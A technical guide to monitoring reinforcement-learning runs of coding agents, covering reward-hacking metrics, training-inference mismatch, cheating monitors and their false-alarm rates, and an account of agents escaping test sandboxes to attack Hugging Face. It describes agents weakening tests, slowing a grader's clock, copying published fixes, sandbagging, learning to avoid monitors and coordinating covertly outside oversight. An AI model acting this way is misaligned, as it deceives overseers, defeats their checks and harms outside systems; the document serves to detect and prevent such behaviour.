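| Gap between generation and training probabilities | Disagreement between two pieces of software | How much it will harm the policy |
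| Tool errors, by type | An outage, a changed tool or malformed calls | Whether the agent could have avoided them |
| Share of tasks never solved | Tasks that are too hard, or broken | Which of these it is |

*Entropy* is −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens, and it is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one of them. The independent quality measure can be the same hidden tests and engineers' verdicts that the team used to accept the reward model, as long as nobody trains on them.

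*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares the reward and a judge's quality score for responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. It counts a case as reward hacking when the reward rises but the judge's score falls. If both fall, optimisation has failed in a different way. If the reward falls while the judge's score rises, the reward model is missing an improvement.

In the most aggressive run, with a GPT-2-sized policy and no KL penalty, 37 of 256 comparisons counted as reward hacking. In 3 of the study's 12 settings, reward hacking showed up on individual prompts but not in averages over all prompts.

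Much of this could be noise. In the aggressive run, the reward and the judge score both changed in 120 comparisons. If they had changed independently, the reward would have risen while the judge score fell in about 34 of those, close to the 37 observed. The method counts almost any change in score, however small. A team using it should first have the judge score the same responses twice, then ignore changes no larger than the difference between the judge's two scores.

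A second judge can add information. Abahana found that two judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of comparisons in the aggressive run. A warning model based on earlier scores, uncertainty, KL, length and repetition caught 79% of later reward-hacking cases, but five in six of its warnings were false. The model's training and test data shared prompts, so it may do worse on new prompts.

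The spread of scores matters because many algorithms compare each rollout with others on the same task. If four repairs score 0.71, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the best one a value of 1.5. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 give the same value. When scores bunch together, the algorithm may therefore be magnifying the reward model's noise. A chart of the spread before normalisation shows when scores are this close.

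Response length can give early warning of instability. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that a surge in average length came before instability, and that lowering the learning rate at that point stabilised training. For agents, the team should plot length separately for each type of task, since a new batch of harder tasks would also raise the average.

The team should also inspect the tasks that the policy never solves before concluding that the policy is weak. Many of these tasks may be faulty, as many were in the Qwen Team's data.

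### Importance ratios and stale rollouts

The policy being trained on a rollout is often slightly different from the one that generated it. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that runs up to 32,000 environments at once with several versions of the policy. Some rollouts are therefore *stale*, meaning the weights have changed since the agent started them.

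The *importance ratio* corrects for this. For each token, it is

ρ = π_current(token | context) / π_generating(token | context).

If the generating policy chose a token with probability 0.2 and the current policy gives it probability 0.3, the ratio of the current probability to the original is 1.5, and the update gives that token 1.5 times its ordinary weight. The PPO algorithm limits how much an update can gain from moving the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

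Small differences in token probabilities add up over a long rollout. The ratio for the whole rollout is the product of the token ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the log ratios of 5,000 tokens vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance of the sum is 5,000 × 0.01² = 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.71. A rollout one standard deviation from the mean has a ratio of about 2 or 0.5, although a typical token's probability changed by only about 1%. At 50,000 tokens, the standard deviation is about 2.2, and the ratio is about 9 or 1/9.

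The calculation assumes the differences are independent. If every log ratio were also shifted by 0.001 in the same direction, the shifts would add 5 to the sum over 5,000 tokens and multiply the ratio by 148.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

Ratios can differ from 1 even when the weights have not changed. Teams usually generate rollouts with software built for speed and compute updates with different software. The two programs round numbers and order additions differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This difference is called *training-inference mismatch*. It is worse in mixture-of-experts models such as Beam, where the two programs may also route the same token to different experts.

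Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the importance ratio into two factors:

ρ = (π_train,new / π_train,old) × (π_train,old / π_generate,old).

The ratio of an action's current probability to the probability with which the agent chose it is the product of two factors, the change caused by updates and the mismatch between the training and generation software. Suppose the generation software gave an edit a probability of 0.20, and the training software gives it 0.16 with the same weights. If an update raises the training software's probability to 0.20, the update factor is 1.25, so PPO may stop encouraging the edit even though its probability is now the same as when the agent chose it.

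*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses VeXact, generation software that reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly, to isolate the effect of the mismatch. In a run with ordinary generation software and a 30-billion-parameter model, the training reward rose to 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. On a separate mathematics test, the model scored 0.067 with the ordinary software and 0.534 with VeXact. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that it can ruin training even when the reward is sound.

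In a related experiment, the average gap in log probability per batch was small, but some tokens differed by almost 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A dashboard should therefore show the largest gaps as well as the mean. The team can compute the gaps from the log probabilities recorded during generation.

Multiplying by the exact mismatch factor removes the bias from each token's probability but can make updates very noisy. Yu and colleagues calculate that, on a trained mixture-of-experts model, it raises an upper bound on this noise to more than twenty times the uncorrected level. Most remedies therefore cap large factors or drop the affected tokens. Others reduce the mismatch itself by using higher numerical precision or, as Beam's developers do, by reusing the recorded expert choices.

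A fixed cap on the mismatch factor mainly affects tokens the model is unsure about. If the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of 2, the mismatch factor is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and λ sets the strictness. This cap treats tokens alike if their odds differ by the same factor, whatever their probability. Their method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three models, though they did not test it on agents that use tools.

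*Beyond Precision* instead attributes the mismatch to the way training develops, because the mismatch grows as gradients become noisier and a lower learning rate suppresses it. The two accounts are compatible. VeXact removes the numerical disagreement, while a lower learning rate seems to keep the policy from amplifying it. Lowering the rate is easier to try, but matching the two programs makes the cause easier to find.

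### Why average KL can stay flat

Gao and colleagues warn that a small but well-aimed change can transform behaviour within a small KL budget. Suppose training raises from 1% to 50% the chance that the login agent starts editing the test file, and this depends on one token in a rollout of 5,000. The KL divergence at that token is 1.6 nats, but it adds only 0.0003 nats to the per-token average.

Positive and negative terms can also cancel when a team averages K1. Besides the distance from the starting model, many teams plot the KL between the policy before and after a set of updates. If the training software recomputes the old probabilities, both sides of that comparison come from the same program, so the chart doesn't show how its probabilities differ from those of the generation software.

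This happened in a smaller VeXact experiment. With ordinary generation software and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, while the K1 and K3 estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700. Using the recorded probabilities instead made the problem visible in both estimates, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

Metrics averaged over all contexts can hide a problem in one kind of context. Aditya Challapally's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (Microsoft, January 2026) describes instability confined to the text agents wrote after a tool call. Loss, reward, entropy and average KL remained stable while this instability grew.

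This happens because tools put the agent in situations that its own writing would rarely produce. For example, the login agent may receive a long error trace from an unfamiliar library. After such a trace, the reference policy assigns low probability to many of the agent's next tokens, so even modest updates produce large ratios. As agents use tools more during training, such situations make up more of the data.

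The diagnostic is the 95th percentile of the absolute log ratio per token, calculated separately for text before and after tool calls. In Microsoft's small reproduction, it stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts and rose steadily after tool calls. Constraining what the tools could return suppressed the rise.

Microsoft also tracks the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where the w are the importance weights. If 99 rollouts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 8.5, so the update is almost as noisy as one based on eight or nine rollouts. The result depends on how the team groups its data, so its trend is more useful than its absolute value.

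The account is a good reason to split every chart by context, which takes little work, but it is weaker evidence about what causes failures. The published experiments were short and small, and Microsoft presents them as showing a pattern rather than precise thresholds. The open-source Post-Training Toolkit includes these diagnostics.

### When the reward model falls behind

If quality falls while the reward rises and the two programs compute matching probabilities, the reward model is the likely problem. The obvious remedy is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's rollouts, which Christiano and colleagues found necessary in their early experiments. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final reward, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances d add up.

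With the constants used earlier and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise the final reward from 1.8 to 4.3. An increase is more credible than this size of increase, which is probably too optimistic because each round restarts on the steepest part of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Aouad and colleagues found that extra labels bring small gains, but they added only labels on the reference policy's responses, so their finding doesn't count against this remedy.

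Because new labels cost money, Ackermann and colleagues propose reusing the old ones by retraining the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. For each response in a pair, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the old one, then multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. They also reset the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

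In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by a larger reward model rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A separate single run shows where the gain came from.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with parts of the optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
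| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for most of the improvement. The reweighting was very mild because the team raised each ratio to the power of 0.001 to limit noise. A pair a million times more likely under the new policy would get only about 1.4% more weight. The comparison also lacks a version that retrains the reward model without weights. It is therefore better evidence for moving the reference than for reweighting old labels.

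*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as input. A small added component combines these activations with the reward model's own representation of the response. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this component and the scoring layer.

R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When the added component was not retrained, the win rate fell to 27.4%, about as low as when random noise replaced the activations.

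R2M needs no new human labels because it treats the highest-scoring response in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. If the reward model gives much higher scores to repairs that weaken the tests than to other repairs, training on these pairs will reinforce the error. The accuracy gain is encouraging, but a team should check it against new human labels of its own agent's responses before relying on it.

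The case for a stronger KL penalty is mixed. In the 2022 experiments, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping, though this may depend on the training settings. Ackermann and colleagues improved ordinary PPO by tuning the penalty, but their full method still did better. They also found that moving the reference policy helped, which suggests that a penalty can hold a policy back too much.

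Abahana tested a different penalty, based on the reward model's uncertainty. The share of reward-hacking cases fell from 14.5% to about 11%, but the uncertainty range for the reduction included zero.

*Early stopping* is the remedy that takes the least work. It requires saved checkpoints and an independent quality measure, and it can't repair the reward model. Luck also affects which checkpoint scores best. Suppose 20 checkpoints each truly solve 60% of tasks and the team tests each on a separate set of 200. On average, the best score will be about 6.5 points too high. The team should retest the chosen checkpoint on new tasks before reporting its quality. If quality began to fall before the run ended, the later rollouts are good candidates for the next batch of human labels.

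## Finding cheating and unsafe actions in rollouts

Metrics can show that a training run has gone wrong, but someone has to look at the rollouts to find out what the agents did. An agent asked to fix the login bug might cheat by weakening the reset test or copying the maintainers' repair from the internet. It might also take an unsafe action, such as deleting user accounts until the error disappears, which matters even if the rollout fails and earns no reward.

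Nobody can read every rollout in a large run, so teams rely on *monitors*, which are rules, classifiers or models that check rollouts for unwanted behaviour.

| Monitor | What it reads | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Commands, file names, network addresses | Almost nothing | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Judge reading actions | Commands, edits and tool results | About a cent per rollout | Cheating that resembles ordinary work |
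| Judge reading reasoning too | The agent's reasoning as well as its actions | Somewhat more | Cheating that the agent justifies well or never mentions |
| Small text classifier | The same text as a judge | Thousands of times less than a judge | Behaviour unlike its training examples |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activations as it writes | Little computing, but needs access to the weights | Behaviour unlike its training examples |
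| Clustering for human review | Summaries of many rollouts | Model calls and reviewers' time | Single events inside a large, ordinary group |

Pattern rules work best for actions that are wrong in any context, such as opening a file of production passwords. They work less well for edits to test files, because some bug reports ask for a new test. A judge can read the bug report and tell whether it called for the edit, but the agent's account can mislead the judge. *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, a post about a tool for viewing agents' actions, describes judges that often failed to flag cheating when the agent gave a sophisticated justification.

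What an activation probe detects depends on how its developers label the training examples. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier trained on activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of cheating and the other on ordinary data. As *hacktrace* (2026) points out, these labels record which version wrote a response. A probe could learn to recognise the style of the version trained on cheating and flag its honest answers too. Developers can get better labels by running the code in each response and checking whether it cheats.

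Some problems show up only when a team compares rollouts. A variable named `pw_guard2` means nothing in one agent's code, but if 400 agents use that name, they probably copied the same source. Judges that read one trace at a time miss such cases, so Stein, Brown and colleagues built Meerkat, which groups similar traces and sends an agent to search the groups. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. It gives the example of a request to click a button on a website, which could be part of a software test or of a fraudulent click farm.

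Grouping rollouts can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies this method to agents learning the board game Diplomacy, using written summaries and features of a model's internal activity. The groups revealed switches between languages, faults in the environment and a new form of reward hacking. For a coding agent, a team could compare the current policy's rollouts with the starting policy's and have people read those in the groups that have grown most.

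### The Qwen Team's monitor, step by step

*The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that combines rules with a reviewing agent and changes as the policy does.

1. Before training, the team removes later commits from each repository's history, since they may contain the repair. It also cuts off network access for tasks that don't need it.
2. During each rollout, the system logs commands, network access, version-history operations, opened and edited files, and the final patch.
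3. The monitor compares the log with a set of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information that might leak and the response. One covers searches for the original pull request, and another covers visits to pages that show the merged patch.
4. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the system applies a penalty to the reward at the level of individual tokens.
5. After each training interval, the team samples new rollouts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the pattern set before the next interval.

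The team's analysis of an earlier set of rollouts shows why the first step is not enough. About 21% of rollouts searched the repository's history, but these rollouts passed the tests slightly less often than average (56.6% versus 60.0%), presumably because the useful commits were gone. Only 4.3% retrieved a published solution, but 72.3% of those passed. A reward based only on tests would tend to make such retrieval more common.

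The opening section gave the average results of training with and without this monitor. The table adds the results for each of the three benchmarks in those averages. A clean pass is one that did not trigger the monitor.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without and with the monitor | Passes won by cheating, without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
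| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

The same monitor shaped the training and scored the results, which partly explains why cheating nearly disappeared. It is harder to explain the gain in clean passes this way. Even if the monitor missed no shortcuts in the other model's clean passes, it would have to have missed them in about a third of the monitored model's to cancel the gain.

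Even so, the gain does not measure how much better the monitored model became at repairing software. The unmonitored model may have looked up repairs that it could have written itself, and the clean score counts these as failures. Running both models without network access, on repositories with no trace of the repair, would give a fairer comparison. Engineers could also read a random sample of clean passes. If they read 300 and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all clean passes involved cheating.

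The sampling rule in the last step is better for finding cheating than for finding unsafe actions. A rollout in which the agent deletes user accounts and then fails the tests is less likely to reach the reviewer unless a pattern already covers deletion. A team that cares about such actions should also review a random sample of failed rollouts.

### Testing a monitor on labelled transcripts

Like a reward model, a monitor needs a labelled test set. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built one called MALT from 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. To find cheating, its staff looked for anomalous scores and suspicious keywords, used a model to classify some transcripts, and then reviewed every candidate by hand. They found 103 cases in which an agent cheated without being told to, and confirmed 1,014 transcripts as harmless.

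METR set its monitors to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, about as many as its staff could review. At that setting, the best monitor caught 87% of the cheating. METR had only about 100 examples, so the true figure could be six or seven points higher or lower. The best monitor caught 78% of *sandbagging* (deliberately doing worse than one can), but most of those examples came from models that METR had told to sandbag.

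MALT also contains 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes are harmless but did not review. METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong, so even a perfect monitor would seem to raise false alarms on about 6% of the transcripts. To measure a false-alarm rate near 1%, a team needs many harmless transcripts and has to review those too. If a monitor wrongly flagged 10 of the 1,014 reviewed transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

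Reading the cases that a monitor misses is also worthwhile. In one, the agent had to make a program run faster but instead slowed the grader's clock by a factor of 1,000. A comment in the code described the change. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also tests its cheating monitor on examples that people found by hand, and reports the number of detected attempts as a lower bound. In one AISI evaluation, a cybersecurity task was misconfigured and impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and this set off an ordinary security alert. Monitoring should therefore include network and access alerts as well as transcript monitors, particularly for actions that reach beyond the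 sandbox.

### How much the reasoning helps

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger set of cheating runs. They told three models from 2026 to look for ways to pass command-line tasks without solving them, and collected 3,632 successful cheats on 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then judged these runs and 2,352 honest ones, with its threshold set to flag 5% of the honest runs.

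| What the judge read | Cheating runs caught |
|---|---|
| Full run, including the instruction to cheat | 82% |
| Instruction removed, reasoning rewritten to avoid mentioning cheating | 62% |
| Commands and their results only | 44% |

The fall from 0.82 to 0.44 overstates the value of reasoning because, as Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, the judge in the top row could see the instruction to cheat. The drop from 62% to 44% is a fairer measure, although rewriting the reasoning may have removed admissions that a real agent would make.

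METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning from its monitors made little difference to how well they detected cheating, perhaps because cheating usually shows in the code. But METR had only a few cheating runs with visible reasoning. *Terminal Wrench* has far more examples, and OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a judge reading the reasoning did much better than one limited to actions and outputs. On balance, the evidence favours having the monitor read the reasoning where it is available, and also testing the monitor without it in case the agent stops writing out its reasoning.

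Belenky and colleagues tried a far cheaper monitor, a classifier with 14 million parameters that ran on a laptop. They estimate that checking a million rollouts would cost about $10,000 with a GPT-5.4 judge and $1 with the classifier. On a cleaned set of runs with visible reasoning, the classifier caught 83% of the cheating at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 71% for the judge. When they removed the reasoning, the classifier caught only 9%, and a version trained on commands and outputs alone caught 23%. A cheap classifier can therefore screen every rollout while the reasoning is informative, but it needs a judge or pattern rules as a backup.

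### Planting a known fault

Transcript labels capture only the cheating that somebody noticed. A team can get more certain labels by planting an opportunity to cheat and recording which agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this with 89 command-line tasks. Each environment contains an extra directory with the solution and the hidden tests, and built-in monitoring records whether the agent reads them.

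Another method is to run two graders on every solution, one with a deliberate weakness and one without. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of weakness. A solution that passes only the weak grader may be cheating. But the weak grader may also have poor tests, so some of these solutions are honest attempts with a bug, and someone still has to read a sample. EleutherAI also proposes putting a few easily cheated problems into the evaluation set as an early warning, but treats how well this works as an open question.

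Faults in a judge are harder to plant because quality itself is uncertain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do it with a test environment called CHERRL. The policy's reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5b,

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge and b is 1 if the response contains a planted feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. The researchers know both parts, so they can see when the policy starts chasing the bonus.

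They define the onset of hacking as the step when two signals have both passed a threshold. One is the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the other is how often high-scoring responses contain the feature. They try 12 combinations of thresholds and use the most common result. Six of eight training runs developed hacking, starting between steps 68 and 478. The two runs that rewarded self-praise started latest, at steps 460 and 478. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor responses than in good ones. Using several planted features will therefore test a monitor at different stages of training.

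Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find the onset from the training log. It has access to prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores. Its tools let it read rollouts, test for common biases, run calculations and keep track of hypotheses. It compares early and late rollouts, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when it began to spread.

The agent found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. The same underlying model in a general coding harness was off by 33. Two simpler monitors judged three examples at each of 16 fixed steps, and both missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Judging each step separately makes a gradual change in style hard to see. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would flag a healthy run.

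### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose a training run produces a million rollouts and 0.1% of them contain a violation. A monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless rollouts. It raises

- 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 true alerts;
- 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alerts.

Only about one alert in 12 is real. If a second check catches 95% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless rollouts, it leaves 855 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so about four in five of the remaining alerts are real. The second check reads only 10,890 rollouts, so it can be a stronger model or a person. OpenAI also monitors in stages, as the next section describes.

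The calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the monitor's. If the second check instead repeats 20% of the monitor's false alarms rather than 2%, nearly 2,000 false alarms remain and only 30% of the alerts are real. A different kind of check, such as rerunning the hidden tests on a clean copy of the code, is less likely to repeat the monitor's errors than another judge with a similar prompt is. No second check can recover the 100 violations that the monitor never flagged.

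A monitor with METR's rates would do worse on rare behaviour. With 87% detection and 5% false alarms, it would produce 870 true alerts and 49,950 false ones from the same million rollouts, so only one alert in 58 would be real. The same monitor would do well on a common problem. The Qwen Team's unmonitored model triggered the behaviour monitor in 38% of rollouts. If that was the true rate of cheating, about 91% of the METR-rate monitor's alerts would be real.

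The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how common a rare violation is. If longer tasks raised the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, there would be 999 more false alerts, about as many as there are violations. A chart of alerts would make it look as if violations had doubled.

### How many rollouts to read

Reading a random sample avoids the monitor's blind spots. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random rollouts is

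1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in one in 1,000 rollouts, a team needs to read 2,995 rollouts, or about 3,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If readers notice the behaviour only 90% of the time, they need to read about 3,330. Reading 3,000 rollouts at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

Such a sample would contain three cases on average, which is enough to discover the behaviour but not to measure how its rate changes. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the team would need about three million rollouts. That is too many to read at random, so the team has to search for specific actions or plant opportunities for the behaviour. A sensible split is for people to read a few hundred random rollouts, a judge to read several thousand more, and pattern rules to run on every rollout.

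### Penalising, dropping or only observing

Once a monitor flags a rollout, the team has to decide whether the flag should affect training.

| Response | Effect on the policy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the rollout | Makes flagged behaviour less likely | The policy learns to avoid the monitor; false alarms punish honest work |
| Drop it from training | Flagged behaviour earns nothing | Cheating that the monitor misses keeps its full reward |
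| Only observe | None | Cheating keeps paying until someone fixes the task or the grader |

Training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection instead of behaving well. Monitoring rollouts without training on the results doesn't create that pressure, and it gives the team a chance to remove the cause of the bad behavior. OpenAI monitored one of its models in real time during training and found cheats and faults in the environment that its engineers could patch. Patching is the best response to a specific loophole, such as a solution left in the repository's history, but it is less useful for a general weakness, such as a judge that gives confident prose higher scores.

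When a team drops cheating rollouts from training, the policy never gets a negative reward for cheating. Cursor had the same problem with invalid tool calls. If the monitor catches nine in ten cheating rollouts, the policy can still learn to cheat from the tenth. A team that drops rollouts should therefore keep them in the log and track how many it drops.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalizing flagged rollouts with dropping them in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ten times per setup on coding problems where it could replace the function that ran the tests. With a simple penalty from either a probe or a judge, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

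Their reward figures show how accurate a monitor has to be. A solution that passed earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flagged rollout lost 3. Suppose the monitor is right with probability a, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability s. The average rewards are then

- 3.5 − 3a for cheating, if it always passes;
- 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a) for honest work, if the code always compiles.

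Honest work earns more points on average than cheating when the monitor's accuracy, a, is greater than 1 − s/2, where s is the success rate of honest attempts. With a success rate of 35%, as in the experiment, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, cheating earns an average of 0.8 points and honest work earns 1.25. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, the monitor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

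Easier problems also reduced cheating when there was no monitor. The policy learned to cheat in all the unmonitored runs on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards for correct solutions make the policy less likely to learn to cheat.

### Which designs held up

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These monitors did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors give the policy no pattern to learn. Four judges also scored about the same on a test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

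Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. But when the team doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. With probes, dropping flagged rollouts worked better than penalising them because it kept the policy from changing its internal activity to suit the probe, though some runs still cheated in ways the probe had never detected. Dropping rollouts had no advantage over penalties with judges.

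Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in two other tasks. In one, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and in the other by filling biographies with invented details. They used easier problems and lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more cheating. If the monitor was a probe, they also dropped flagged rollouts; otherwise, they switched to a stronger judge.

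| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | No reduction in cheating | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In both medical results, cheating fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and using the probe lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The probe did badly on biographies because it caught 68% of invented details in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. These results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning, and the researchers already knew about the loopholes. A larger agent working over many steps has more ways to cheat, so a team should treat these designs as starting points and label fresh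 rollouts after each interval to check whether the monitor still works.

It also helps to keep one check out of training altogether, which would have resolved much of the doubt about the Qwen Team's result. A second judge may be too similar to the one used in training to serve as this check. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Hidden tests, planted opportunities to cheat and engineers who run the code are less likely to fail in the same way.

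## Monitoring coverage, alerts and stopping a run

A monitor protects a run only if it receives the run's rollouts and somebody acts on its alerts. So a team has to decide which runs to cover, whom to alert, who may stop a run and who may restart it. All four went wrong in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

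### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it list several earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The knowledge stayed with one internal team |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during an evaluation | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
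| July 5 | An outage of a shared service, and signs that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about |
| July 7 | | Resumed the evaluations |
| July 19 | A security alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the evaluations, and linked them to the breach the next day |

By July 5, two groups of staff had seen a message board, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about it or understand its significance. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board. By July 8, the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new one. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week later.

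Wiping the board could not change what the policy had already learned. The main model in the attack had trained while an earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs behind that model, and that training had reinforced it. A team that repairs only the environment may restart the run with a policy that still looks for the same opportunities.

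### Monitors that did not cover the evaluations

OpenAI already had monitors reading agents' reasoning in many of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers, because the company wanted to measure the most its models could do. That is a good reason to switch off safeguards that block an agent, but not to leave out a monitor that only observes, since observing doesn't change the score.

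OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after using the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour, which is like testing a reward model on its training pairs. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false pages the system would have sent in the same weeks. A team making such an estimate could replay several ordinary weeks through its old and new monitors and count the pages from each.

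Paging someone earlier might not have prevented the breach either. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and the people who investigated it correctly identified the cause, but no rule required them to stop the run.

### The rules OpenAI adopted in August

Under the new rules described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that use tools need monitoring if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. Astra, a later model with stronger hacking abilities, needs monitoring whenever it uses tools.

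Activation classifiers, similar to the probes described in the previous section, check every token the model generates. They pass suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. The investigators examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

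Under this rule, staff must justify continuing rather than stopping. On June 27, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so if the alert had counted as severe, the new rule would have meant they were expected to pause.

An hour can still pass between detection and a pause, and a slow monitor adds to the delay. In July, agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its servers. Alerts therefore have to catch earlier behaviour, such as probing the network, and irreversible actions need a check before they happen. OpenAI's coding product offers such a check, in which a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, which were also retrospective, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout tested.

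Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, though OpenAI reports large differences between workloads. If generating rollouts takes 60% of a training run's computing power, monitoring adds about 12% to the total.

### What outside reviewers could check

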